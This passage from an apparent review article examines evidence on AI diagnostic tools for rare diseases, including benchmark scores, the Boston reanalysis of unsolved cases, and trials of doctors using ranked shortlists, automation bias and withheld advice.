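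Three specialists also studied 200 cases in which DeepRare left the right disease out of its first five entries. The cases were drawn from all its tests on findings alone. In 41% of them, the system had given the wrong weight to the findings. In some, it relied on a common antibody result and gave too little weight to a very low level of alkaline phosphatase, a much more specific clue. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that looks almost the same, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of CTCF-related disorder. More careful reasoning could correct the first kind of error, but telling look-alike diseases apart often requires a genetic test.

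Ten physicians reviewed 180 of DeepRare's answers and judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant to its conclusions. The rest included web addresses that the system had made up. A reference can pass this check even when the diagnosis is wrong, because an article may accurately describe a disease that the patient doesn't have.

### The comparison with physicians

DeepRare also did better than five physicians who each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. Its Recall@1 was 64.4%, compared with the physicians' average of 54.6%, and its Recall@5 was 78.5%, compared with 65.6%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with other software, but the conditions were unlike those of a clinic.

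The physicians and DeepRare received the same HPO terms, which software had extracted from outpatient notes. The physicians didn't see the notes and couldn't question or examine the patient, so they lacked information they could have gathered in a clinic, such as whether a child's symptoms get worse after meals. They could use search engines and reference works but not AI tools.

The researchers began with 200 patients and dropped 37 because the physicians thought their notes contained too little information. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for about 105 of the remaining 163. If the 37 had been included and DeepRare had failed on all of them, its Recall@1 would have been 52.5%. The physicians would probably have done badly on those patients too, so excluding them may not explain DeepRare's lead. But it does make both scores a poor guide to ordinary outpatient work, where many notes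 are short.

Recall@5 may slightly favour DeepRare because it always listed five diseases, while the physicians could list fewer if they felt confident. This can't explain DeepRare's ten-point lead in ranking the correct disease first. DeepRare was evidently better than these physicians at matching a coded list of findings to a rare disease, which is one part of diagnosis.

### Exomiser on sequenced patients

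Exomiser has a longer record with real patients than any LLM system. *The Monarch Initiative in 2019* lists the 100,000 Genomes Project, the Undiagnosed Diseases Program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Europe's Solve-RD project among Exomiser's users. The tool ranked the right gene first for 82.6% of the 4,877 diagnosed patients in the study that Reese and colleagues cite. If it did equally well in a programme that diagnosed 25% of its patients, as the British pilot did, its first-ranked gene would be known to be right for only about 21 of every 100 people sequenced.

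Exomiser is much more accurate when it uses patients' clinical findings. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* covers 134 people with retinal diseases and known genetic diagnoses. Exomiser ranked the right variant first for 74% and in the first five for 94%. Without the HPO terms describing the patients' findings, these figures fell to 3% and 27%. Since everyone in the test had a retinal disease, much of the benefit may have come simply from the terms steering the program towards genes that affect the retina.

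Databases of known harmful variants can also raise the scores. *aiDIVA*, which combines conventional variant-ranking models with an LLM, was tested on two groups of solved cases. It ranked the right variant in the top three for 97.4% of older cases, most of whose variants were already in such databases. It did so for 93.3% of cases collected after the models were trained, whose variants weren't yet in the databases. A version that used no information from the databases scored 83.9%, which is probably the most realistic figure for a patient with a newly discovered variant.

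All these scores come from patients with known diagnoses. The NIH programme also tried Exomiser on 21 people whose conditions its specialists had been unable to diagnose. *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* reports that Exomiser's rankings led to diagnoses for two of them. The gene responsible ranked first in both cases, out of 107 candidates for one patient and 221 for the other. Exomiser suggested a plausible candidate for 17 of the remaining 19 families, but most of these suggestions depended on indirect evidence from interacting proteins. Because Exomiser almost always offers a plausible gene, its suggestions do little to show doctors which genes deserve months of laboratory work.

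Stenton and colleagues (2024) describe a contest in which 16 teams ranked variants for real families. The best entries ranked the correct variant in their top five for 13 of 14 solved families. The contest also led to diagnoses for two unsolved families after RNA sequencing confirmed the predictions. Some teams had reviewed their lists by hand, so the results don't reflect the performance of software alone.

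### The 18 diagnoses in Boston

In June 2026, news reports on a study in *NEJM AI* said that AI had helped diagnose 18 children with rare diseases. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI had reviewed 376 unsolved cases, 18 of which ended in a diagnosis. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) wrongly described the researchers as reviewing the genetic data of 18 patients. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) gives the results for each group.

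| Group | Share diagnosed | Diagnoses | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 | 15 |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 | 100 |
| Neuromuscular diseases | 6.6% | 4 | 61 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 1.0% | 2 | 200 |
| All groups | 4.8% | 18 | 376 |

The groups differ partly because some conditions are more likely than others to be caused by a single gene. The share for early psychosis is very uncertain, because two successes in 15 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%.

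For each case, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model received HPO terms, basic details such as age and sex, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a table of variants that had passed an initial filter. Most tables also included data from both parents. The model searched the literature and proposed genetic explanations with supporting evidence. It could combine clues that a simple ranking might have missed. In one patient with early psychosis, it linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to heart and immune problems and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which further sequencing confirmed.

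At least two members of the team reviewed each suggestion under the standard rules for classifying variants. A diagnosis counted only if the reviewers classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team told the family. These criteria are strict, so there is little reason to doubt the 18 diagnoses.

The researchers didn't measure how many wrong suggestions the model made. The best available figure comes from OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded talk by three of the researchers. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's rare-disease research centre, said that the model usually proposed between two and six changes per case, and that perhaps none of them would be right. If that held for all 376 cases, experts had roughly 750 to 2,250 suggestions to review, or about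 40 to 125 for each diagnosis. Most might take only a few minutes to dismiss, but Catherine Brownstein, another of the researchers, said that checking a variant by hand can take several hours before it turns out to be wrong.

Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made the diagnosis but it wasn't in the record the team was using. These cases are good evidence that the model can find the right answer, since it wasn't given the diagnosis, but they didn't bring those families a new one. The other 11 make up 2.9% of the cases.

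The study also shows how poorly results on solved cases predict results on unsolved ones. In an earlier test, the same workflow found the right gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 solved cases (94%). In a set of solved neuromuscular cases, it did so for 45 of 57 (79%). The researchers had used these cases to improve the prompt, which probably raised the scores. Even so, the main reason for the fall to 4.8% on unsolved cases must be that earlier analyses had already failed on them. Nobody knows how many of the other 358 cases any tool could have solved.

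The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the diagnoses needed an LLM. Several of the variants were already listed as harmful in public databases, and an ordinary reanalysis with up-to-date software might have found them. Solve-RD researchers used this kind of reanalysis on data from 6,004 families without a diagnosis and diagnosed more than 500, or about 8%, according to *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases*. This doesn't mean the LLM did worse than Solve-RD's methods, because specialists had already examined many of the Boston cases several times. Running both methods on the same patients would show how they compare.

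### Evidence from patients followed forward in time

In a prospective study, researchers record a tool's list before anyone knows the diagnosis, then follow the patients to see whether the list included the correct diagnosis and how long it took to reach that diagnosis. The meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, which searched for studies up to February 2026, found no prospective validation of an LLM system for rare diseases. None of the studies it included measured time to diagnosis.

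*Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026), a later review of a wider range of tools, includes 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children, published up to June 1, 2026. Twelve had some prospective component, and 21 tested a tool on data from outside the original source. Only six were mainly about LLMs. Many of the others used facial photographs or medical images to recognise particular conditions, so even the 12 studies with a prospective component may provide little evidence about ranked lists of diseases. The Boston study doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it looked back at old cases and didn't measure time saved, cost or changes in care.

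Chen and colleagues tried to estimate from past records how much time RaDaR could save. They gave it each patient's record as it built up over several visits, and checked whether it ranked the final diagnosis near the top before doctors first recorded suspecting it. Suppose the boy's doctors noted his delay at three, his retinal disease at five and his cataract at eight, when they first suspected disease A. If RaDaR ranked disease A near the top after the visit at five, it would appear to be three years ahead of the doctors.

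The actual time saved could be much shorter. A doctor would still have had to choose disease A from several candidates, order the right test and wait for the result. Doctors may also suspect a disease before they write it down. Because such an evaluation includes only patients with a known final diagnosis, it doesn't show how many other people would have had unnecessary tests after an early but wrong suggestion.

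The closest thing to evidence from everyday care comes from the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario in Canada, where a program called ThinkRare searches for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease and should be referred for genetic testing. According to an article in JMIR, a medical journal, ThinkRare has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70% so far, which implies that about 30 patients had completed testing. That rate is far above the 25% to 31% in the national programmes, but ThinkRare may have started with the clearest cases. The 70% also doesn't show how many patients with rare diseases the program failed to flag, or how much sooner the 21 were diagnosed than they otherwise would have been.

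## Studies of doctors working with a shortlist

A shortlist can contain the right disease and still not help the patient, because a doctor has to recognise which entry is right. Many studies don't test this step and instead compare the scores of doctors and software on the same cases, as Zhao and colleagues did with DeepRare and five physicians. A few researchers have shown doctors a tool's real output and checked whether their diagnoses improved. Doctors with a list generally did better than doctors without one, but worse than the tool alone.

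### Rare blood diseases

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested seven LLMs on 158 unpublished admission records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Each patient had one of nine rare blood diseases, and each LLM listed ten possible diagnoses. The best LLM, o1-preview, listed the right disease for 70.3% of patients, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.577. This average counts a patient as 1 if the right disease is first, 0.1 to 0.5 if it is lower on the list, and 0 if it is missing, so o1-preview must have ranked the right disease first for between 45% and 56% of patients. For another 14% to 25%, the right disease was lower on the list, and a doctor would have had to choose it over the first entry.

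The researchers then recruited 28 doctors from the hospital, seven at each of four levels: doctors who had finished residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five randomly assigned cases in three steps, always in the same order. They first gave a diagnosis from the record alone. They answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

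The doctors' scores rose significantly after they saw the list, and the reasoning added no significant further gain. Only the two less experienced groups improved significantly. They had started well behind the haematologists, but the four groups no longer differed significantly after seeing the list. Each group had only seven doctors, so these results don't prove that the groups had become equal or that the specialists gained nothing.

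Yu and colleagues also found that the odds of a doctor's answer failing to improve were about 46 times as high when the right disease was missing from the list as when it was included. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

The researchers concluded that wrong lists often mislead doctors, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. It groups doctors whose answers stayed the same with doctors whose answers got worse, so a doctor who was wrong from the start and received no useful suggestion counts the same as one who abandoned the right diagnosis. The odds ratio therefore can't show how many answers got worse.

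Doctors rated the wrong lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show that doctors could recognise a wrong list while using it.

The LLMs also tended to fail on the same patients as doctors. Yu and colleagues graded the diagnoses that doctors had written at admission, and the grades correlated with the LLMs' mean reciprocal rank (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A list helps most when it includes a correct diagnosis that the doctor would have missed, so this overlap makes the lists less useful than a recall of 70% might suggest.

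### Forty orthopaedic cases

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cases, each about a different disease, from descriptions in China's rare-disease registry. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right main diagnosis in 67.5% of them, while ChatGPT-5.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so in 90%. The researchers chose Claude for the next stage because its five alternatives included the right disease in one of the four cases it got wrong.

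The 42 participating doctors were orthopaedic specialists, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior. They diagnosed all 40 cases without looking anything up, then diagnosed them again later the same day with Claude's main diagnosis, its five alternatives and a brief rationale. Every doctor's accuracy improved, with the average rising from 42.2% to 68.8% for the intermediate doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% for the senior ones.

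Together the doctors gave 1,680 pairs of answers:

| Before seeing Claude's output | After | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 808 |
| Wrong | Right | 435 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

The zero is less reassuring than it looks because Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most doctors in both groups had already got those four wrong. Claude therefore had few chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. After seeing its output, most of the senior doctors correctly diagnosed one of the four, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, in which a narrow ribcage restricts breathing. This was the case in which Claude had listed the right disease as an alternative, so the senior doctors had apparently chosen it over Claude's main diagnosis. Most doctors in both groups remained wrong on the other three.

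Doctors also rejected correct diagnoses from Claude. Even if all 42 doctors had failed on all four of the cases that Claude got wrong, that would explain only 168 of the 437 answers that stayed wrong, so at least 269 came from the 36 cases in which Claude's main diagnosis was right. When the right diagnosis was at the top of the page, doctors gave it as their own answer only 71% to 82% of the time. Strict marking may account for some of these failures, because a name slightly too broad or too narrow counted as wrong.

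Doctors' opinions of the tool, as scored on a questionnaire, had almost no correlation with how much it improved their accuracy (−0.06).

### PhenoBrain's doctors were not assisted by it

In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, Mao, Huang and colleagues compared a program called PhenoBrain with 50 specialists from 23 Chinese hospitals, using 75 patients with 16 rare diseases. The 25 senior doctors averaged 16 years' experience and the 25 junior ones 9.6 years. Each doctor diagnosed six patients from their own specialty, and four doctors diagnosed each patient.

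The doctors answered twice, the second time with help from websites, medical literature and records of similar patients, but not PhenoBrain's list. This help raised their Recall@3 from 46.8% to 51.1%. PhenoBrain reached 61.3% when choosing only among diseases that the patient's department would treat, and 58.7% when choosing among all 9,260 diseases in its database.

Mao and colleagues then simulated a collaboration by using a formula to merge each doctor's ranking with PhenoBrain's, which raised Recall@3 to 76.8%. The improvement shows that the doctors and the program often succeeded on different patients. But the simulation didn't test how doctors would use PhenoBrain's list, because the formula gives weight to every suggestion, while a doctor can quickly dismiss an unfamiliar disease.

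*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* describes a similar comparison, in which nine clinicians working without outside help and an LLM system diagnosed the same 110 cases. It also measures the clinicians and the system separately.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool

When doctors diagnose the same case twice, their second answer can improve for reasons unrelated to the tool. They have had more time to think, and they may remember which details puzzled them. The orthopaedic doctors were also not allowed to use reference works, so a textbook might have given them some of the same gain.

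Chen and colleagues measured this effect in a randomised trial of RaDaR, their LLM for rare diseases. They recruited 84 doctors in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology from 28 hospitals. Of these, 76 finished, half of whom had four years' experience or less. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases from a Beijing hospital, first unaided and then with help. One group could search the internet but not use LLMs, while the other could use both the internet and RaDaR.

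| Group | Doctors | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with help | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 40 | 11.5% | 28.0% | 16.5 |
| Internet and RaDaR | 36 | 13.3% | 49.4% | 36.1 |

In the randomised comparison, RaDaR's effect was 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). The RaDaR group gained 36 points, but doctors without RaDaR also improved considerably with a second look and a search engine, so a before-and-after study of the RaDaR group alone would have overstated the effect. The orthopaedic study had no such comparison group, so it is unknown how much of its 25-point gains came from Claude. In the PhenoBrain study, looking things up raised the specialists' accuracy on their first diagnosis by only 4 points, so the size of the overstatement may vary a lot with the doctors and the cases.

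Chen and colleagues' analysis excluded the eight doctors who dropped out. If the two groups started with 42 doctors each, six of the eight came from the RaDaR group. Even if those six had got every case wrong, the group's average would have been about 42%, still well above 28%.

Asking doctors for an unaided answer first could also make a tool look less useful than it is, because they may be reluctant to give up a diagnosis once they have committed to it. A list shown at the start might have a larger effect, or might stop them from thinking of other diseases. The trial of RaDaR can't be used to test these possibilities, because both groups began unaided.

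### Why the pair can do worse than the tool

*RareLens* reports an experiment in which 23 doctors from ten hospitals assessed the cases of 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. For each case, one doctor used RareLens and a different doctor did not, so no doctor could remember the case from an earlier assessment. To succeed at the first visit, a doctor had to flag the patient as likely to have a rare disease and then include the correct disease in a list of five.

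| Rare-disease patients | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to have a rare disease | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Flagged, with the right disease in the top five | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Share of flagged patients with the right disease in the top five | 19% | 57% | 67% |

Doctors using RareLens trailed the tool by 20 points overall, but by about 10 points among the patients they flagged. Much of the gap therefore arose earlier, when doctors decided a patient probably didn't have a rare disease. The last row is only a rough comparison, because the three groups flagged different patients.

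The paper also reports that, at the first diagnosis, doctors with RareLens were right in 47.4% of the cases that doctors without it got wrong, and wrong in 4.8% of the cases that doctors without it got right. Because different doctors gave the two answers, some of the 4.8% may be cases in which the doctor with RareLens was the weaker of the two.

The doctors formed their own impression before choosing whether to open RareLens's output, so some may never have seen its correct answers. Others may have seen them and disagreed. The researchers suggest that doctors hold on to their first idea and distrust advice that conflicts with their own judgement, but didn't measure either tendency. Both could be especially harmful with rare diseases, because the most valuable suggestion is often one that the doctor has never considered.

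RareLens's developers cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies from many fields, which found that people working with AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. This tended to happen when the AI alone was more accurate than the person. For example, suppose a tool is right in 60 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 30, unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. On average, 18 of the 30 rejected answers would be right, so the doctor would have to diagnose more than 18 of those patients correctly to improve on the tool. That means being more accurate than the tool on those patients. A less accurate doctor can improve on the tool only by overruling it mainly when it is wrong.

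### From recall to the final diagnosis

The final accuracy of a doctor with a list depends on three quantities:

final accuracy = R × s + (1 − R) × u

Here R is the tool's Recall@k, the selection rate s is how often the doctor chooses the right disease when it is on the list, and u is how often the doctor finds it when it is not. Suppose Recall@10 is 70% and the doctor solves 10% of the cases that the list misses. A doctor with a selection rate of 50% is then right in 38% of all cases, and one with a selection rate of 90% is right in 66%.

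If the same tool ranks the right disease first in 50% of cases, a doctor who always chose the first entry would be right 50% of the time. To do better, the doctor has to pick the right disease in more than 67% of the cases where it is listed. This is hard when the right disease is far down the list. If disease A is seventh on the list for the boy with rod-cone dystrophy, his doctor has to choose it over six higher-ranked diseases, perhaps without ever having seen a patient with disease A.

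A longer list can lower the final accuracy. Suppose a tool's recall is 60% with five entries and 70% with ten, but the doctor's selection rate falls from 75% to 60% because there are more plausible alternatives to reject. If u stays at 10%, final accuracy drops from 49% to 45%. No study described here varied the length of the list to see whether the selection rate falls as the list grows.

The next table compares the doctors' accuracy with that of the tool they used.

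| Study | Doctors without the tool | Doctors with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, intermediate doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% (main diagnosis) |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% (main diagnosis) |
| Chen and colleagues | 28.0% (internet only) | 49.4% | 66.9% (Recall@5, larger set of cases) |
| *RareLens*, first visit | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% (flagged and in the top five) |

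RaDaR's 66.9% comes from 211 records at the hospital that supplied the trial's cases. If its recall was the same in the trial, the doctors' selection rate was probably between 60% and 74%. It would be 60% if they solved 28% of the cases RaDaR missed, as the internet group did overall, and 74% if they solved none of them. The rate may have been even lower, because the trial accepted closely related diagnoses from doctors, while RaDaR's answers counted only if they named the exact disease or a synonym.

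### Which doctors benefit, and from what kind of advice

Evidence on whether junior doctors gain more is mixed. In the blood disease study, only the less experienced doctors improved significantly, whereas junior and senior orthopaedic doctors both gained about 25 points. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference by experience. The results probably differ partly because some doctors had more room to improve. The haematologists were working within their own specialty and started with high scores, but even the senior orthopaedic doctors missed about four cases in ten.

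Medical students have the most room to improve. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM gave the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM were right and none of the others were. A suggestion can evidently help a great deal when the user would not otherwise have thought of the disease.

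Randomised trials of LLM help with diagnosis have not all found a benefit. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors given a list of possible diagnoses scored only 2.5 points higher than doctors given no advice (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0), even with credit for a right answer anywhere in the top five. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found a clearer gain from suggestions during a simulated consultation. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of 140 consultations with the tool and 65% of 120 without it. Neither experiment focused on rare diseases, so the results may not apply to them.

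### Confidence in wrong answers

Chen and colleagues also asked doctors how confident they were in each diagnosis. Doctors using RaDaR made fewer mistakes, but they gave high confidence ratings to 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. That works out at about 60 confident errors in 180 cases (33%) with RaDaR and 39 in 200 (20%) without it.

The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory, and they didn't test what doctors would do next. In a clinic, a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis might stop looking for the right one, while a doctor who is unsure might order another test or refer the patient to a specialist. A tool could therefore increase the number of correct diagnoses and still delay the right diagnosis for some patients when its suggestions are wrong.

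## What doctors do when the order is wrong, and the safeguards proposed

A doctor who accepts a wrong first entry may be showing automation bias, which means relying on a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) uses the term for both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Two other habits can lead to the same wrong answer. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of LLMs on patients with two conditions at once, describes anchoring as holding on to the first hypothesis, and satisfaction of search as stopping once one diagnosis is found.

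Suppose the boy with developmental delay, rod-cone dystrophy and polar cataract has disease A, but the program ranks disease B first and disease A fourth. Disease B explains the delay and the retinal degeneration but not the cataract. A doctor who accepts disease B because the program ranked it first shows automation bias. A doctor who settles on disease B and dismisses the cataract as a coincidence shows anchoring. A third doctor sees that disease B explains two findings and stops reading before the fourth entry. All three write down disease B, and most experiments record only that answer, so their results don't show why each doctor chose it.

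LLMs can also anchor on the findings they see first. In *CLIMB*, when a consultation contained evidence for two equally severe diagnoses, GPT-5.6 found the one whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. If a doctor starts a patient's description with the findings that fit a favoured diagnosis, the LLM might therefore rank that diagnosis first.

### Experiments with wrong advice

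None of the experiments below used a ranked list of rare diseases, so they are only indirect evidence about shortlists. The closest to ordinary diagnosis is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had the original recommendations, and the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

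Doctors with the original advice gave the right top diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). The 76.1% includes three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with altered advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three. Many doctors therefore overcame the errors or never consulted the advice. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none because it had no group without an LLM.

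A mammography experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
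|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists lost 37 points. This protection may be weaker when the disease is rare, because an experienced radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms, while an equally experienced paediatrician may never have seen disease A and so have little basis for doubting a confident suggestion.

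*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* reports an experiment that varied whether doctors saw correct or incorrect suggestions first. The order of the cases had no significant overall effect on their scores, which is some evidence that the run of ten correct suggestions did not make the radiologists more trusting.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and its sources. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial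 with pathologists.

| Task | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | Right first answers given up, among those that wrong advice contradicted | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Tumour-cell estimates | Right judgements overturned by wrong advice, among all assessments with AI | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| Lung pathology | Errors adopted from the AI, among all observations | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
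| Lung pathology | The same errors, among observations where the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 (10%) |

The 0.2% is low mainly because the pathology model was wrong in only 2.3% of observations. Rare-disease tools are wrong far more often, so the more relevant rates are those among cases with wrong advice, 10% and 35%. Time pressure didn't change how often the tumour-cell experts gave in to wrong advice, but it made their resulting errors larger.

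### Changes to the form of the list

No experiment described here changed the order of a rare-disease list while keeping its entries the same. The closest is the radiology trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which varied the form of the advice. It randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without help or with one of three GPT-4 outputs: a single diagnosis, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

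Radiologists were more likely to give a wrong first diagnosis as their own answer when it came with a list of alternatives. Those with the list did so 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation beside the diagnosis was sound, compared with 25% to 31% for those with a single diagnosis and 30% for those with reasoning. Seeing four less convincing alternatives may have made the first entry look stronger, but the experiment didn't test this.

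The three groups also faced different errors. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the reasoning format. Some of the extra errors may have been ones that radiologists would have made unaided. The researchers' checks gave conflicting results on how much this matters. A regression that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured reasoning over the list. But in cases where the three outputs were all right or all wrong, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list and 94.0% with reasoning.

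To measure the effect of position alone, researchers could give doctors the same ten diseases for the same patient, randomly place the right one first, third or seventh, and compare how often doctors choose it. They could also change which diseases are listed. One experiment in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* removed the most likely diagnosis from the suggestions because the researchers suspected that family doctors were using the list to confirm what they already believed.

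### When the tool withholds its advice

If wrong advice misleads doctors, a tool could give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested whether doctors then behave as they would without the tool. They recruited 259 clinicians, mostly hospital doctors, to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

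Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw a score for every condition. For the other group, the researchers hid a hand-picked set of scores that were right only about 10% of the time. They replaced each with the message "the model defers to you". The clinicians first had to answer a question correctly to show they knew the message didn't mean the condition was absent. The table covers only the conditions with these poor scores.

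| | No AI | Poor scores shown | Poor scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the poor scores restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, but it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They made fewer false diagnoses than they had without AI but missed more real ones. The abstract of an earlier version reports relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses (7 percentage points) and 35% in missed treatments (11 percentage points). Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence that hiding scores leads clinicians to miss treatments than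 that it leads them to miss diagnoses.

Clinicians may have taken the lack of a score to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had answered the question correctly. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and from 30% to 43% among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

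The result matters for systems such as the one from Jiang and colleagues, which endorses the first entry for some patients and leaves the other lists unmarked. A doctor could read an unmarked list as a sign that the patient has no rare disease. If a system endorsed the first entry for one patient in ten, the other nine would get unmarked lists, and many of those lists would still have the correct diagnosis first.

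### The cost of a wrong first entry

When the first disease on the list is wrong, the doctor usually tests for it before diagnosing it. If the boy's test for disease B comes back negative, the family has lost time and perhaps money, but the doctor can return to the list. An unclear result is more dangerous. Sequencing might find a variant of unknown effect in the gene for disease B, and a doctor who already believes the boy has the disease could take it as confirmation.

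The mistake can then affect the boy's family. Relatives may be tested for a variant that didn't cause his condition, and a negative result could falsely reassure his sister. Advice about future children may also be wrong. If disease B is recessive, each later child of the same parents has a 25% chance of having it. If disease A is dominant and arose from a new variant in the boy, the risk to his siblings is usually low, but each of his own children has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. Parents who are wrongly told that he has disease B might decide against another child because of a 25% risk that doesn't apply to them, and he might grow up not knowing that he could pass on disease A.

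A doctor who stops at the first entry may also fail to check for a treatable disease lower on the list. If the patient has Wilson disease, for example, copper continues to build up in the body while the doctor investigates something else. None of the experiments here followed patients to count such harms.

Accuracy scores can hide the right diagnoses that doctors give up when a tool contradicts them. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 12 of 100 rare-disease patients, close to the unaided rate in the RaDaR trial, and a tool's first entry is right for 50, including 7 of those 12. Suppose also that the doctors respond to advice as the dermatology doctors did, adopting 64% of the tool's right answers when their own were wrong and giving up 35% of their own right answers when the tool contradicted them. They would gain about 28 diagnoses from the 43 patients whom only the tool diagnosed correctly,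 and lose about 2 from the 5 whom only they diagnosed correctly.

That leaves 45 patients for whom the doctor and the tool are both wrong. They count as errors before and after the advice, so the tool's wrong first entry appears to have had no effect, even if it made the doctor too confident to refer the patient. The RaDaR trial raised this concern.

### Right suggestions that doctors ignore

A warning that makes doctors distrust the first entry can also make them reject it when it is right. In the dermatology study, doctors who had started with a wrong answer did not switch to the LLM's correct one in 61 of 171 cases. The orthopaedic specialists who used Claude also rejected some correct diagnoses, even when they were at the top of the page.

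The balance between the two errors depends on how often each can occur. Wrong advice can replace a right answer only if the doctor already had one. In the invented group of 100 patients, only 5 right answers were at risk, while 43 patients depended on the doctor accepting a suggestion. A safeguard that saved both lost diagnoses but made doctors reject three more correct suggestions would reduce the number of patients diagnosed. The same safeguard might be worthwhile for common diseases, which doctors often recognise unaided.

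### Recording one's own diagnosis first

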